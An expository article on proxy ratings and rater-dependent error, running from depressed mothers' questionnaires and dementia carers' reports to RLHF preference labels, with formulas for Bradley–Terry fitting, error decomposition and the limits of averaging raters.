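# Proxy ratings as training signals: errors that depend on who does the rating

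## Proxy ratings and how they become training signals

A proxy rating is one that a person gives about someone else or on their behalf. Parents rate their children's moods, relatives rate the pain of people who can no longer describe it, and paid workers rate chatbot answers that somebody else will read. Clinicians, survey researchers and AI developers all depend on proxy ratings, but these ratings partly reflect the person who gave them.

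A mother with depression fills in a questionnaire about her eight-year-old son. For the item "often seems unhappy", she can choose "not true", "somewhat true" or "certainly true". She marks "certainly true" for this and several similar items, and the clinic enters her total score in the boy's file. Everyone who later opens the file reads the total as a fact about the boy. It may be accurate, since she sees him every day. But Lopez, Tinella and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments* that depressive or pessimistic informants may overstate the condition of the person they describe, and the total doesn't distinguish the boy's unhappiness from his mother's.

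The boy is the *affected person*, the one whose state or preference the rating should capture. His mother is the *rater*, though a carer, a paid annotator or an AI model can also fill this role. Her answers are a *proxy rating*. If the boy filled in the form himself, his answers would be a *direct rating*. His mother might tick a wrong box because the doorbell rang, but such slips tend to average out over many items and many mothers. An error caused by her low mood does not average out in the same way, because it shifts her answers to every item about sadness in the same direction, and a mother in better spirits would not make it. Systematic error that varies with some characteristic of the rater is *respondent-dependent error*. Such characteristics include the rater's mood, her knowledge, the instructions she received and the group she belongs to.

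A patient's direct rating serves as the reference point for judging a proxy, but it can be wrong. Researchers usually measure a proxy's precision by how closely the answers match the patient's own, and a proxy's bias by how far they run systematically above or below the patient's, as Lopez and colleagues explain. Both measures treat the patient's answer as free of error. Yet a man with dementia may not notice how much he forgets, a claimant may have a reason to exaggerate, and people who have lived with a condition for years adapt to it and come to perceive it differently. When a daughter rates her father's memory as worse than he does, we can't tell from the gap alone which of them is wrong.

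### Reporting a state and judging on someone's behalf

Proxies do two different jobs. One is to report another person's state, such as how much pain someone is in, whether they are anxious, or how often a child hits other children. These questions have a correct answer, at least in principle, and the difficulty for the rater is finding it. A carer can count falls, for example, but has to infer worry. Lopez and colleagues separate overt behaviour, such as eating, driving or falling, from covert behaviour, such as remembering or reasoning, which only the person concerned can witness.

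Medical regulators use the word "proxy" more narrowly. According to *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both use it to mean someone who answers as if they were the patient. The regulators distinguish this from an observer's report, which covers what a bystander can see, such as behaviour that goes with pain but not the intensity of the pain. Lapin and colleagues found no consistent definition outside the regulators' documents. Part of the confusion is that a carer can answer from either of two viewpoints. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a carer who estimates how much pain the patient is in, and one who estimates how much pain the patient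 would say she was in. The broad sense of "proxy rating", any rating by someone other than the affected person, includes all of these.

The other job is to judge on someone's behalf, for example which of two care homes your father would have chosen, or which of two chatbot answers would serve a particular user better. The rater has to know something about the person and then weigh the options as that person would. Even when she has every fact right, she can weigh the options wrongly by letting her own taste influence her.

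AI researchers explicitly ask annotators to rate responses on someone else's behalf. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally try out language models, six annotators read a description of a persona, a programming request and two responses. They were told to pick the response that better served the person described, and that correctness was not the criterion. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), annotators read other people's conversations and assessed them as if they were the users. These proxy ratings can be checked against direct ones, because the users also evaluated each conversation afterward. The persona study doesn't allow this check because its personas exist only as written descriptions.

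The jobs sometimes overlap. A carer who rates a patient's quality of life reports some facts (he walks to the shop, he sleeps badly) and also judges, on his behalf, how much each one matters in his life.

### Why anyone asks a proxy

In medicine, a proxy usually does the rating because the affected person cannot. Infants and toddlers cannot fill in forms, people with advanced dementia may not understand the items, and people near death may be too ill to try. A study that includes only patients well enough to respond describes a healthier group than intended. Lopez and colleagues list avoiding this bias among the main reasons for using proxies, along with being able to keep following patients as they decline. Convenience is another reason. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* (Baidoo, Salihu and Salihu, 2024) describes proxy reporting as a way to include older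 adults at little or no cost, with relatives, paid or unpaid carers and health professionals serving as raters.

Regulators discourage proxy reports, especially of symptoms that only the patient can know, and accept them mainly where self-report is impossible. Dagne and colleagues point out that where researchers most need proxies, as in advanced dementia, they have no self-report to compare the proxy report with.

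AI developers often use proxies for reasons of money and logistics, whereas in late dementia proxies are a necessity. Most people who use a chatbot can say which answer they prefer, and some products ask them, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side. A developer who wanted some direct ratings could usually get them. But developers want a large, steady supply of careful judgments on chosen topics, often before the model has any users, and paid annotators can deliver that on a schedule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as running for about six weeks and gives roughly half a million dollars as an example of a smaller one. Using AI models as raters costs even less.

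### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these judgments important. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. After its initial training, it tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers first train it on example conversations until it follows instructions. RLHF then proceeds in three steps.

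Developers begin by collecting *preference comparisons*. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which is better. The form may let her mark how much better, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer she chose and which she rejected. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the other one.

Next they fit a *reward model*, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that produces this number. The link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

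$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A's chance of winning is $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to each score. The right-hand form shows that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. With equal scores, the probability is one half. With a gap of 0.3 in A's favour, it is $1/(1 + e^{-0.3})$, or about 0.57, so the formula predicts that about 57% of judgments will go to A.

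Fitting runs this backwards. The developers know the choices and want the scores, so they adjust the reward model until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a penalty,

$$-\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

and training lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset. The penalty is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. If many annotators judged the same pair and 57% of them chose A, the best-fitting gap for that pair would be close to 0.3.

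The formula contains no term for the annotator, so it fits the same gap to any 57% split in favour of A. Nearly all annotators may find the two answers about equally good, with a slight lean towards A, or 57% may strongly prefer A while the other 43% strongly prefer B.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting version. No annotator needs to look at these answers, because the reward model scores them based on what it learned from annotators' earlier comparisons.

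Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so it still depends on the same labels. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, developers can often do without raters. In many training pipelines, another AI model makes the comparisons. Lambert notes that how developers of the newest models divide the work between human and AI raters is not publicly known. An AI judge that picks the better answer for some user gives a proxy rating, just as a paid annotator does.

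The mother's questionnaire and the annotator's comparison are therefore more alike than they appear. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measure of an answer's quality. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer different answers than they otherwise would. If they are right, a developer who treats the label as a fact about the answer makes the same mistake as the clinic that treats the questionnaire total as a fact about the boy.

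### Annotator, user and third persons

It is less obvious whom a rating concerns with a chatbot than it was with the boy. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get her father, who has early dementia, to stop driving. One answer suggests hiding the car keys, and the other suggests a medical assessment and a conversation with him. An annotator who has never met either of them compares the answers. The woman is the *user*. Her father is a *third person*, someone who takes no part in the exchange but is affected by its outcome. The annotator is neither, and has nothing at stake in the answer.

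Which of them is the affected person depends on what the developers want the label to capture. If they want answers that users find helpful, it is the daughter. If they want answers that avoid harm, the father counts too, and the annotator has to judge on behalf of a man who took no part in the conversation. InstructGPT was an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's paper on it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), discusses the model's alignment to the labelers, the researchers who wrote their instructions and the company's customers. It adds that those customers do not represent all users, let alone everyone the models affect. OpenAI's researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

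The same label can be a direct rating for one person and a proxy rating for another. When the daughter presses thumbs-up, she directly rates how well the answer suited her. If her thumbs-up is used to judge whether the answer was good for her father, it is a proxy rating, and she may have her own interests in the matter. Similarly, when paid annotators write the prompts they then judge, they are the users of those conversations and their choices are direct ratings. Those choices become proxy ratings once the developer treats them as a guide to what other users would want. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the prompt writer and the labeler should be the same person, since the worry is that people reward answers that agree with them.

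### When the annotator is a proxy

Only some annotators act as proxies for other people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give annotators, often without saying which.

Under what he calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They might be asked, for example, "Which best fits company policy?" The annotator is a proxy for the company, not for the user or any third person. InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants' labels agreed with their own, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. An annotator in this role who disagrees with the designers has made an error.

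When ratings serve as evidence, annotators help the designers find something out. Sometimes that is a plain fact, such as whether a statement is true, and the annotator is not a proxy for anyone because her answer is simply right or wrong. Sometimes it is what a community thinks, which a developer can learn in two ways. The developer can ask an annotator whether most people would find a response offensive, which makes her a proxy for most people. Or the developer can recruit a representative sample and ask each member what they find offensive. Each member then gives a direct rating, and the developer learns the community's view by counting the ratings.

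Under authority, the annotators' own judgment settles the matter because they are a representative group with some standing to decide how the system should behave. They decide for a wider public, but they are not proxies in the sense of guessing another person's answer.

Developers who want the annotator's own preference can ask for it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions and to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests. If an annotator in Brazil and one in France rank the same responses differently, neither has made a mistake. Coyne therefore objects to using agreement between annotators as a quality check in such cases. Checking for agreement is sensible when all annotators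 aim at the same target, but when the developer wants each annotator's own preference, it penalises the differences the developer set out to record.

Many instructions don't specify whose judgment the annotator should give. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that a conscientious annotator could interpret those words according to company policy, her own understanding or her community's standards. One annotator might then answer for OpenAI, another for herself and a third for a user she imagines. The dataset records their choices in the same format, and the reward model is trained on them as if all the annotators had answered the same question.

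## How a rating divides into the person rated, the rater and chance

The mother's total for her son is a single number, but statisticians treat such a rating as a sum of several parts. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives to person or item $i$, then

$$y_{ij} = a_j\theta_i + b_j + c_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ (theta) is the true value, the thing the rating should capture. Suppose the questionnaire gives an unhappiness score between 0 and 10, the boy's true value is 4, and his mother's answers add up to 6. With some invented numbers, her score could come about like this:

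| Term | Name | Amount | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_j\theta_i$ | rater slope × true value | 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 | She reacts more strongly to real sadness than most raters do |
| $b_j$ | rater offset | +1.0 | She scores every child a point higher than other raters would |
| $c_i$ | shared bias | −0.5 | The boy hides his sadness from all adults |
| $d_{ij}$ | rater-by-item error | +0.4 | He reminds her of her brother, who was often sad |
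| $e_{ij}$ | chance | +0.3 | The doorbell rang and she ticked a wrong box |

A rater with a slope of 1.2 exaggerates the differences between children, while one with an offset of +1 gets the differences right but rates every child a point too high. Slopes and offsets are only meaningful relative to other raters, so we set the slopes to average one and the offsets to average zero over everyone who could have done the rating. Rater-by-item error and chance also average zero over these raters, so their average rating is $\theta_i + c_i$. The term $c_i$ includes any error they all share, even if it is the same for every child.

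Only repeated ratings can separate the rater's own error from chance. If the mother filled in the questionnaire again next week, she would still see her brother in the boy, but she probably wouldn't tick the same wrong box. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which AI models do the scoring, therefore ran every judgment three times.

Part of the mother's offset may come from a trait that a researcher can measure, such as depression. We can then split the offset again:

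$$b_j = \lambda w_j + u_j$$

In this formula, $w_j$ is the difference between the mother's trait and the average rater's, and the contamination, $\lambda$ (lambda), is how many points each unit of that difference adds to her ratings. The remainder, $u_j$, includes other influences, such as a habit of ticking the higher box. If the mother scores 4 points above average on a depression scale and $\lambda$ is 0.2, contamination accounts for 0.8 of her one-point offset. Contamination does not include any real effect of her depression on the boy. If living with a depressed mother makes him sadder, his true value rises, and a rater who notices this is right.

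### Errors that weaken an association and errors that create one

Researchers usually want to know how a score relates to something else, for example whether unhappy children get lower marks at school. How much rating error distorts the result depends on whether the error is related to the other variable, in this case school marks.

*Classical error* has nothing to do with it. This kind of error averages zero, has the same spread for everyone, and is unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the analysis. Suppose chance is the only error in the unhappiness ratings, and a researcher uses them to predict marks. If marks really change by $\beta$ (beta) for each point of unhappiness, the change she finds is

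$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\beta, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and $\rho$ (rho) is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from true differences between children. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to planning repeat measurements, gives the same formula. The shrinkage, called *attenuation*, happens because some children with high scores aren't especially unhappy and have ordinary marks, so unhappiness looks less important than it is. If half the variance in the ratings is chance, a true effect of −0.6 looks like −0.3.

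Blood tests for fasting insulin have noticeable random error, so they show a weaker association with insulin sensitivity than exact measurements would (Berglund, 2012, *Regression dilution bias*). Researchers can estimate the size of this error by measuring some people twice, then divide the observed effect by $\rho$ to correct for it.

With a single error-prone predictor, the researcher knows that the true association is stronger than the observed one. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, the usual significance test also remains valid, although it misses more real effects. With more variables, the effect of even random error becomes hard to predict. *Random measurement error* gives examples about cardiovascular risk factors that include a confounder, a variable related to both the predictor and the outcome. In these examples,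 random error in either the predictor or the confounder could weaken the association, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged.

*Differential error* is related to another variable of interest. Suppose a researcher asks whether depressed mothers have unhappier children, and only the mothers rate. Each point of a mother's depression really changes her child's unhappiness by $\beta$, and it also adds $\lambda$ to her rating. If slopes are one and the other errors are unrelated to depression, the researcher finds

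$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \beta + \lambda$$

With $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, she finds an association that doesn't exist. With $\beta = -0.1$, she finds +0.1 and gets the direction wrong. Recruiting more families only makes her more confident in the wrong number. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns researchers who use language models as annotators of the same problem. When annotation errors correlate with other variables in a regression, the estimates stay wrong however small the average error is.

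The formula describes a single point in time. In *Skill formation and the trouble with child noncognitive skill measures*, Del Bono, Kinsler and Pavan (2026) modelled how parents and children develop together. They apply the term "contamination" to parents' reports of their children's social and emotional skills, and found that ignoring it made the mothers' own skills look less important for the children's development, the opposite of what one would expect from $\beta + \lambda$ with a positive $\lambda$.

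Differential error can also inflate an association between test scores and home background. Education researchers often ask pupils how many books there are at home, because the answer predicts test scores well. Engzell (2016), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, compared the answers of 197,387 ten-year-olds in 40 countries with their parents' answers. About 60% of the pupils chose a different category from their parents, and underreporting was much more common than overreporting. Among pupils whose parents reported 26 to 100 books, 57% of the weakest tenth of readers chose a lower category, compared with 35% of the strongest tenth. Weak readers seem to be unaware of many of the books around them. Because they underreport more often, books look more closely tied to reading than they are.

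Parents can miscount too, and they buy more books for children who like reading. Engzell therefore also compared girls with boys, since girls read better on average but are not born into homes with more books. Girls reported more books than boys. The answers from parents of girls and parents of boys differed much less, and only for children's books. Misreporting by pupils would account for about three quarters of the upward bias in the median country if parents made no errors, and about half if a fifth of parents chose the wrong category. Random error in the pupils' answers also weakens the association, so the net bias can be upward or downward. Researchers had taken the strength of the association as a sign that pupils' answers were reliable, although some of it came from the errors.

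### Which raters rate which people

In a study where each mother rates only her own child, every child has a different rater. Statisticians call this a *nested* design, and it cannot separate the offset from the true value. Suppose the slope is one and the other errors are zero. A score of 6 can then come from a child at 4 whose mother has an offset of +2, or from a child at 6 whose mother has an offset of zero. In general, for any number $t$,

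$$(\theta_i - t) + (b_j + t) = \theta_i + b_j$$

so the data look the same whichever $t$ is right. Asking the mother again next week reduces only chance. Adding a thousand families adds a thousand unknown offsets along with a thousand unknown true values. The researcher needs some other information, such as ratings from a teacher who knows many of the children, or direct ratings from the children themselves.

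A mother who rates two sons makes the problem smaller, because her offset drops out of the difference between them. The same thing happens when an annotator compares answers A and B. If we think of her choice as depending on the difference between two private ratings, that difference is

$$y_{Aj} - y_{Bj} = a_j(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (c_A - c_B) + (d_{Aj} - d_{Bj}) + (e_{Aj} - e_{Bj})$$

A generous annotator is equally generous to both answers. Her mood or temperament can affect the comparison only by changing her slope or by making her favour one kind of answer over another. The second effect is part of $d_{ij}$.

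In a *crossed* design, several raters rate the same items. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every rater scored every combination of system and sentence from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which differ from the panel's average of 3.51 by −0.65, +0.84 and −0.20. All three rated the same emojis, so the differences between their averages must come from the raters. The best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. If each rater had scored different systems, the systems scored by the most generous rater would almost certainly have ranked highest.

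Sadab and Sakhawat's data also help to distinguish shared bias from rater-by-item error. One rater gave about 0.33 more points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and the third showed no clear preference for length. If extra emojis don't capture a sentence's emotion any better, the panel's average preference for them is shared bias, and each rater's departure from that average is rater-by-item error. The average number of emojis in a system's outputs accounted for 79% of the variance in scores between systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the new ranking of systems bore almost no relation to the original.

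Many annotation projects fall between the two designs, with some items going to several raters and most to one. Where raters share items, statistical models can estimate their offsets and slopes. But even a fully crossed design does not remove shared bias, because $\theta_i$ and $c_i$ appear together in every rating of item $i$, and comparing raters cannot separate them.

### What averaging removes

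The usual remedy for an unreliable rater is to average the answers of several raters. To see how much this helps, suppose every slope equals 1, so that rater $j$'s error on item $i$ is $c_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$. Let this error have mean $\mu$ and variance $V$ over all items and raters, and let $\gamma$ be the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. If raters' other errors are unrelated, only the shared bias $c_i$ correlates their errors, so $\gamma V$ is the variance of $c_i$ across items.

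The average of $k$ ratings has an error of $\mu$ plus the average of $k$ deviations from $\mu$. Its mean squared error is therefore $\mu^2$ plus the variance of that average. To find this variance, we add up $k$ variances of size $V$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $\gamma V$, one for each ordered pair of raters, and divide by $k^2$:

$$\frac{kV + k(k-1)\gamma V}{k^2} = \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

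Adding $\mu^2$ gives the full formula:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, use it to compare people and AI models that answer for a group.

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. Let $\mu = 0.3$, $V = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. With one rater, the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.09. With ten raters it is 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.28, so adding nine raters removes about three quarters of the error. Adding ninety more lowers it only to about 0.20, and it stays above 0.19 however large the panel is.

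Adding more items does not make up for having too few raters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the general rule that averaging divides the variation from raters, items and repetitions by the number of each. Sadab and Sakhawat's three raters disagreed about which systems were better, and removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. More sentences would have measured the same three raters' preferences more precisely. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking from 290 sentences would take 27 raters, and that with only three raters no number of sentences would be enough. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports the same result for AI judges.

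Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but high agreement does not show that error is low. With slopes of one, the correlation between two raters' scores across many items is

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta + c)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta + c) + \mathrm{Var}(d) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The offset $b_j$ is missing because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Two of Sadab and Sakhawat's raters had a correlation of 0.17, yet their agreement was slightly worse than chance on a measure that takes offsets into account.

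Shared bias appears in the formula alongside the true value, so it can increase agreement. If the true values have a variance of 1, and rater-by-item error and chance together also have a variance of 1, the correlation between two raters is 0.5. Adding a shared bias that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the true values raises the correlation to 0.67, although every rater has become less accurate. For example, ten carers might all rate a patient's pain 3 out of 10 because he never grimaces, when he would rate it 7. Raters who disagree a lot can still produce a good average if their errors are mostly independent.

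### One shared truth or several

So far, $\theta_i$ has had a single value for each item. That makes sense for a patient's pain, but people may disagree about whether a remark is offensive without any of them being wrong. Averaging ratings should bring a developer closer to a single truth as long as shared bias is small, but if annotators have different truths, the average may be a view that none of them holds. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for both situations and a test to tell them apart.

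In the version with one shared truth, a label depends on the true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and situational noise. An ambiguous sentence can mislead everyone, an annotator without medical knowledge may repeatedly misjudge medical claims, and a tired annotator makes slips. These three sources of error correspond roughly to $c_i$, $b_j$ and $e_{ij}$, and this version has no rater slope. Because labels are categories, the components add up to a tendency to choose the correct label, which a further formula converts into a probability. In the version with individual truths, each annotator has her own true label, which combines a shared reading with a stable personal departure from it. This departure replaces $d_{ij}$ but no longer counts as error.

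Chew and colleagues applied the framework to natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators had labelled 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given it.

The researchers first treated the label with the most favourable judgments as correct. The odds of an error were then about nine times higher on ambiguous items. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so this measure partly reflects the disagreement it is supposed to explain. Next, the researchers counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected her own explanation for it. The rate of these errors varied widely between annotators but hardly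 varied between items. The odds of such an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items, where annotators were more likely to stand by their own readings.

Chew and colleagues modelled the probability that one annotator, acting as judge, would accept a label. If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everybody. If truth differs between individuals, more should come from the labelers and from particular pairings of labeler and judge, because people who read a sentence alike accept each other's labels. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for labelers.

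Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their results more closely fit a mixture of individual and shared truths, which is what they expect for most tasks. Items account for about four times as much variance as pairings do, and labelers for almost none, which is not the pattern they predict for individual truths. The largest share comes from the judges, some of whom were stricter than others, but a strict judge may simply score everything lower (a rater offset). The estimate of how much judges vary is also rough because there were only four annotators.

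The evidence for situational noise is also weak, because the two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same label, not two occasions on which an annotator labelled the same item. As for the pairings, Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. They recommend crossed designs with more raters and repeated judgments, which would make the components easier to separate.

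## Raters who read their own state into the person they rate

A depressed mother who rates her son as unhappy may be describing him, herself or both. If hers is the only rating, researchers can estimate only the sum of her depression's real effect on the boy ($\beta$) and the bias it adds to her answers ($\lambda$). A teacher's rating of the same boy helps to separate the two because the teacher, though she has biases too, doesn't share the mother's mood.

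Del Bono and colleagues made this comparison with data from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born in the United Kingdom between 2000 and 2002. They selected 12,530 children in two-parent families. When the children were 3, 5, 7 and 11, one parent, nearly always the mother, rated their behaviour and emotions. An interviewer also rated each child at age 3, and a teacher did so at the later ages. Economists call the qualities rated here, such as emotional stability and self-control, "noncognitive skills". Del Bono and colleagues measured the parents' own noncognitive skills using questions about psychological distress and satisfaction with life, so for parents the term means roughly mental health.

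### The mother's mental health and her rating

On average, mothers rated their children a little more negatively than teachers did, and mothers in poor mental health differed most from the teachers. Del Bono and colleagues predicted the ratings from the mother's mental health, holding constant the child's test results and the mother's schooling. When a mother's mental health was one standard deviation better, her rating of the child was 0.299 standard deviations higher, while the teacher's or interviewer's rating was only 0.071 higher. If all these raters judge the same qualities, and the errors of teachers and interviewers are unrelated to the mother's mental health, then 0.071 is the real association and the remaining 0.23 or so is bias from the mother's own mental health.

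But mothers and teachers may have been judging different qualities, because some of their questions differed. When the children were 7 and 11, both filled in the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which scores each of several kinds of problem from 0 to 10. Del Bono and colleagues scaled the scores so that a higher number means fewer problems. The table shows how many points higher a child scored when the mother's mental health was one standard deviation better.

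| Part of the questionnaire | Mother's rating | Teacher's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional symptoms | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Conduct problems | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hyperactivity | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Problems with other children | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The association is about three times as strong in the mothers' answers, even though the questionnaire is the same.

The coefficient on test results was 0.264 for teachers' ratings and 0.194 for mothers' ratings at the same ages. Interviewers' ratings also followed test results more closely than mothers' did. This suggests that teachers don't simply notice less than mothers do, because a less observant rater's ratings should have weaker associations with everything, including test results. It doesn't settle the matter, because teachers care about schoolwork and interviewers had just given the child some of the tests. A good performance could have influenced either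 group's view of the child's behaviour.

Fathers' ratings provide a better test. When mothers did the rating, the mother's mental health predicted the rating with a coefficient of 0.281, and the father's with only 0.044. In the 443 cases where a father did the rating, his own mental health was the stronger predictor, at 0.225 compared with 0.155 for the mother's. When the mothers of the same children answered in another year, the mother's mental health was again the best predictor, which suggests that the fathers' result isn't just due to these fathers being unusually involved with their children. The sample of fathers is small and unrepresentative, but the change in coefficients between mothers' and fathers' ratings is statistically significant.

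Mothers in good spirits also seem to read their own state into their children. When Del Bono and colleagues repeated the analysis without mothers who had moderate or severe symptoms, the gap between mothers' and teachers' ratings remained large.

### A policy that changes only the rater

When Del Bono and colleagues allowed for contamination, an improvement of one standard deviation in the mother's mental health when the child was 3 raised the child's noncognitive skills at age 11 by 0.10 standard deviations. When they used only parents' ratings and took them at face value, the estimate was 0.05. Taking the mother's rating at age 3 at face value counts part of her own mental health as the child's skill. Because her mental health tends to last, it also raises her rating at age 11, so the child's early skill wrongly appears to have persisted. The difference between the two estimates just misses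 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In policy evaluations, contamination can instead make a policy appear to have a benefit it doesn't have. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns some families to free child care and later asks all the mothers about their children. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the child care can still change the mothers, who then rate their children differently.

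Del Bono and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large this problem could be, using their model, which separates contamination from skill by comparing parents' ratings with those of teachers and interviewers. In one simulation, a policy improves mothers' mental health by one standard deviation when the children are 3 and does nothing for the children directly. The children's scores on the mothers' questionnaires rise at once by 0.075 to 0.15 standard deviations, although no child has changed. In later years the children benefit somewhat from their mothers' better health. At age 5, the score for emotional symptoms is 0.147 standard deviations better than without the policy, but only about a third of that gain is real. After eight years, roughly half of the measured gain is still contamination.

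The real benefit of the simulated policy stays fairly constant as the children grow up, but it appears to fade in the mothers' ratings of conduct because the contamination in those ratings shrinks.

The distortion is smaller when a policy helps mothers and children equally. In a second simulation, both improve by 0.2 standard deviations, similar in size to the negative effects that economists found for subsidised child care in Quebec. Contamination then accounts for 3% to 24% of the measured gain, depending on the child's age and the kind of problem. If a policy helped children but left their mothers more distressed, the mothers' ratings would understate the benefit.

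These figures assume that teachers' errors are unrelated to the mother's mental health. But a distressed mother who tells the teacher how difficult her son is could make the teacher's rating more negative too. In their second simulation, Del Bono and colleagues set the correlation between teachers' errors and mothers' mental health at 0.5, and the average share of contamination at age 11 rose from 13% to 27%. Their main estimates are therefore probably too low if mothers influence teachers in this way.

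### Carers of people with dementia

The evidence on carers is similar but weaker. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, studied 175 people with dementia living at home, along with their carers, who were mostly spouses and children. Three times over a year, the carers rated the patient's health and their own on a scale from 0 (worst imaginable) to 100 (best imaginable). Carers who rated their own health highly also tended to rate the patient's highly, with correlations of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20. Arons and colleagues interpret this as projection, meaning that carers read part of their own quality of life into the patient.

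The carers also answered five specific questions about the patient and about themselves, on topics such as walking, washing and pain. The correlations for these scores were only 0.11 to 0.13 and were not statistically significant. A carer's own state may affect answers to a broad question about the patient's health more than answers about whether the patient can wash himself.

Arons and colleagues found only partial support for projection when they examined which aspects of the carer's life were related to the patient's rating. Carers rated their life as a whole on a four-point scale, and each step up was associated with almost 6 more points for the patient on the 100-point scale. But each step up in the carer's finances was associated with 5.5 fewer points, the opposite of what projection would produce, and the carer's mood had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that better-off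 carers may see dementia as a greater loss, but they did not test this.

Projection also cannot explain why carers' ratings of patients are so low on average. The carers gave themselves an average of 79 points, the patients gave themselves 73, and the carers gave the patients 65. If the carers had only been mixing the patient's state with their own, their average rating of the patients should have fallen between 73 and 79. Projection could still explain why some carers rate patients higher than others do.

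More seriously, the analysis did not account for the patient's actual condition. When a man with dementia wanders at night, life gets harder for both him and his wife, so her two ratings would fall together even if both were accurate.

Comparing proxy ratings with the patients' own ratings avoids part of this problem. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* (Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) used data on 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries. Each patient rated 13 aspects of their life, such as energy, family and memory, and a carer rated the same aspects for the patient. Total scores range from 13 to 52. For the 854 patients living at home, relatives and other informal carers gave an average of 28.8 points, compared with 33.5 from the patients. In nursing homes, staff did the rating, and their average of 31.5 was one point below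 the patients' own. It is not possible to tell from these data whether the smaller gap comes from the setting or from the kind of rater.

Römhild and colleagues then tried to predict the gap between the carer's rating and the patient's own. A carer who gives a low score because the patient is miserable creates no gap if the patient gives the same score. Among carers at home, those who felt more burdened gave lower ratings relative to the patient's, by about 1.6 points for each standard deviation of burden. The researchers had decided beforehand that gaps of up to 3 points were acceptable.

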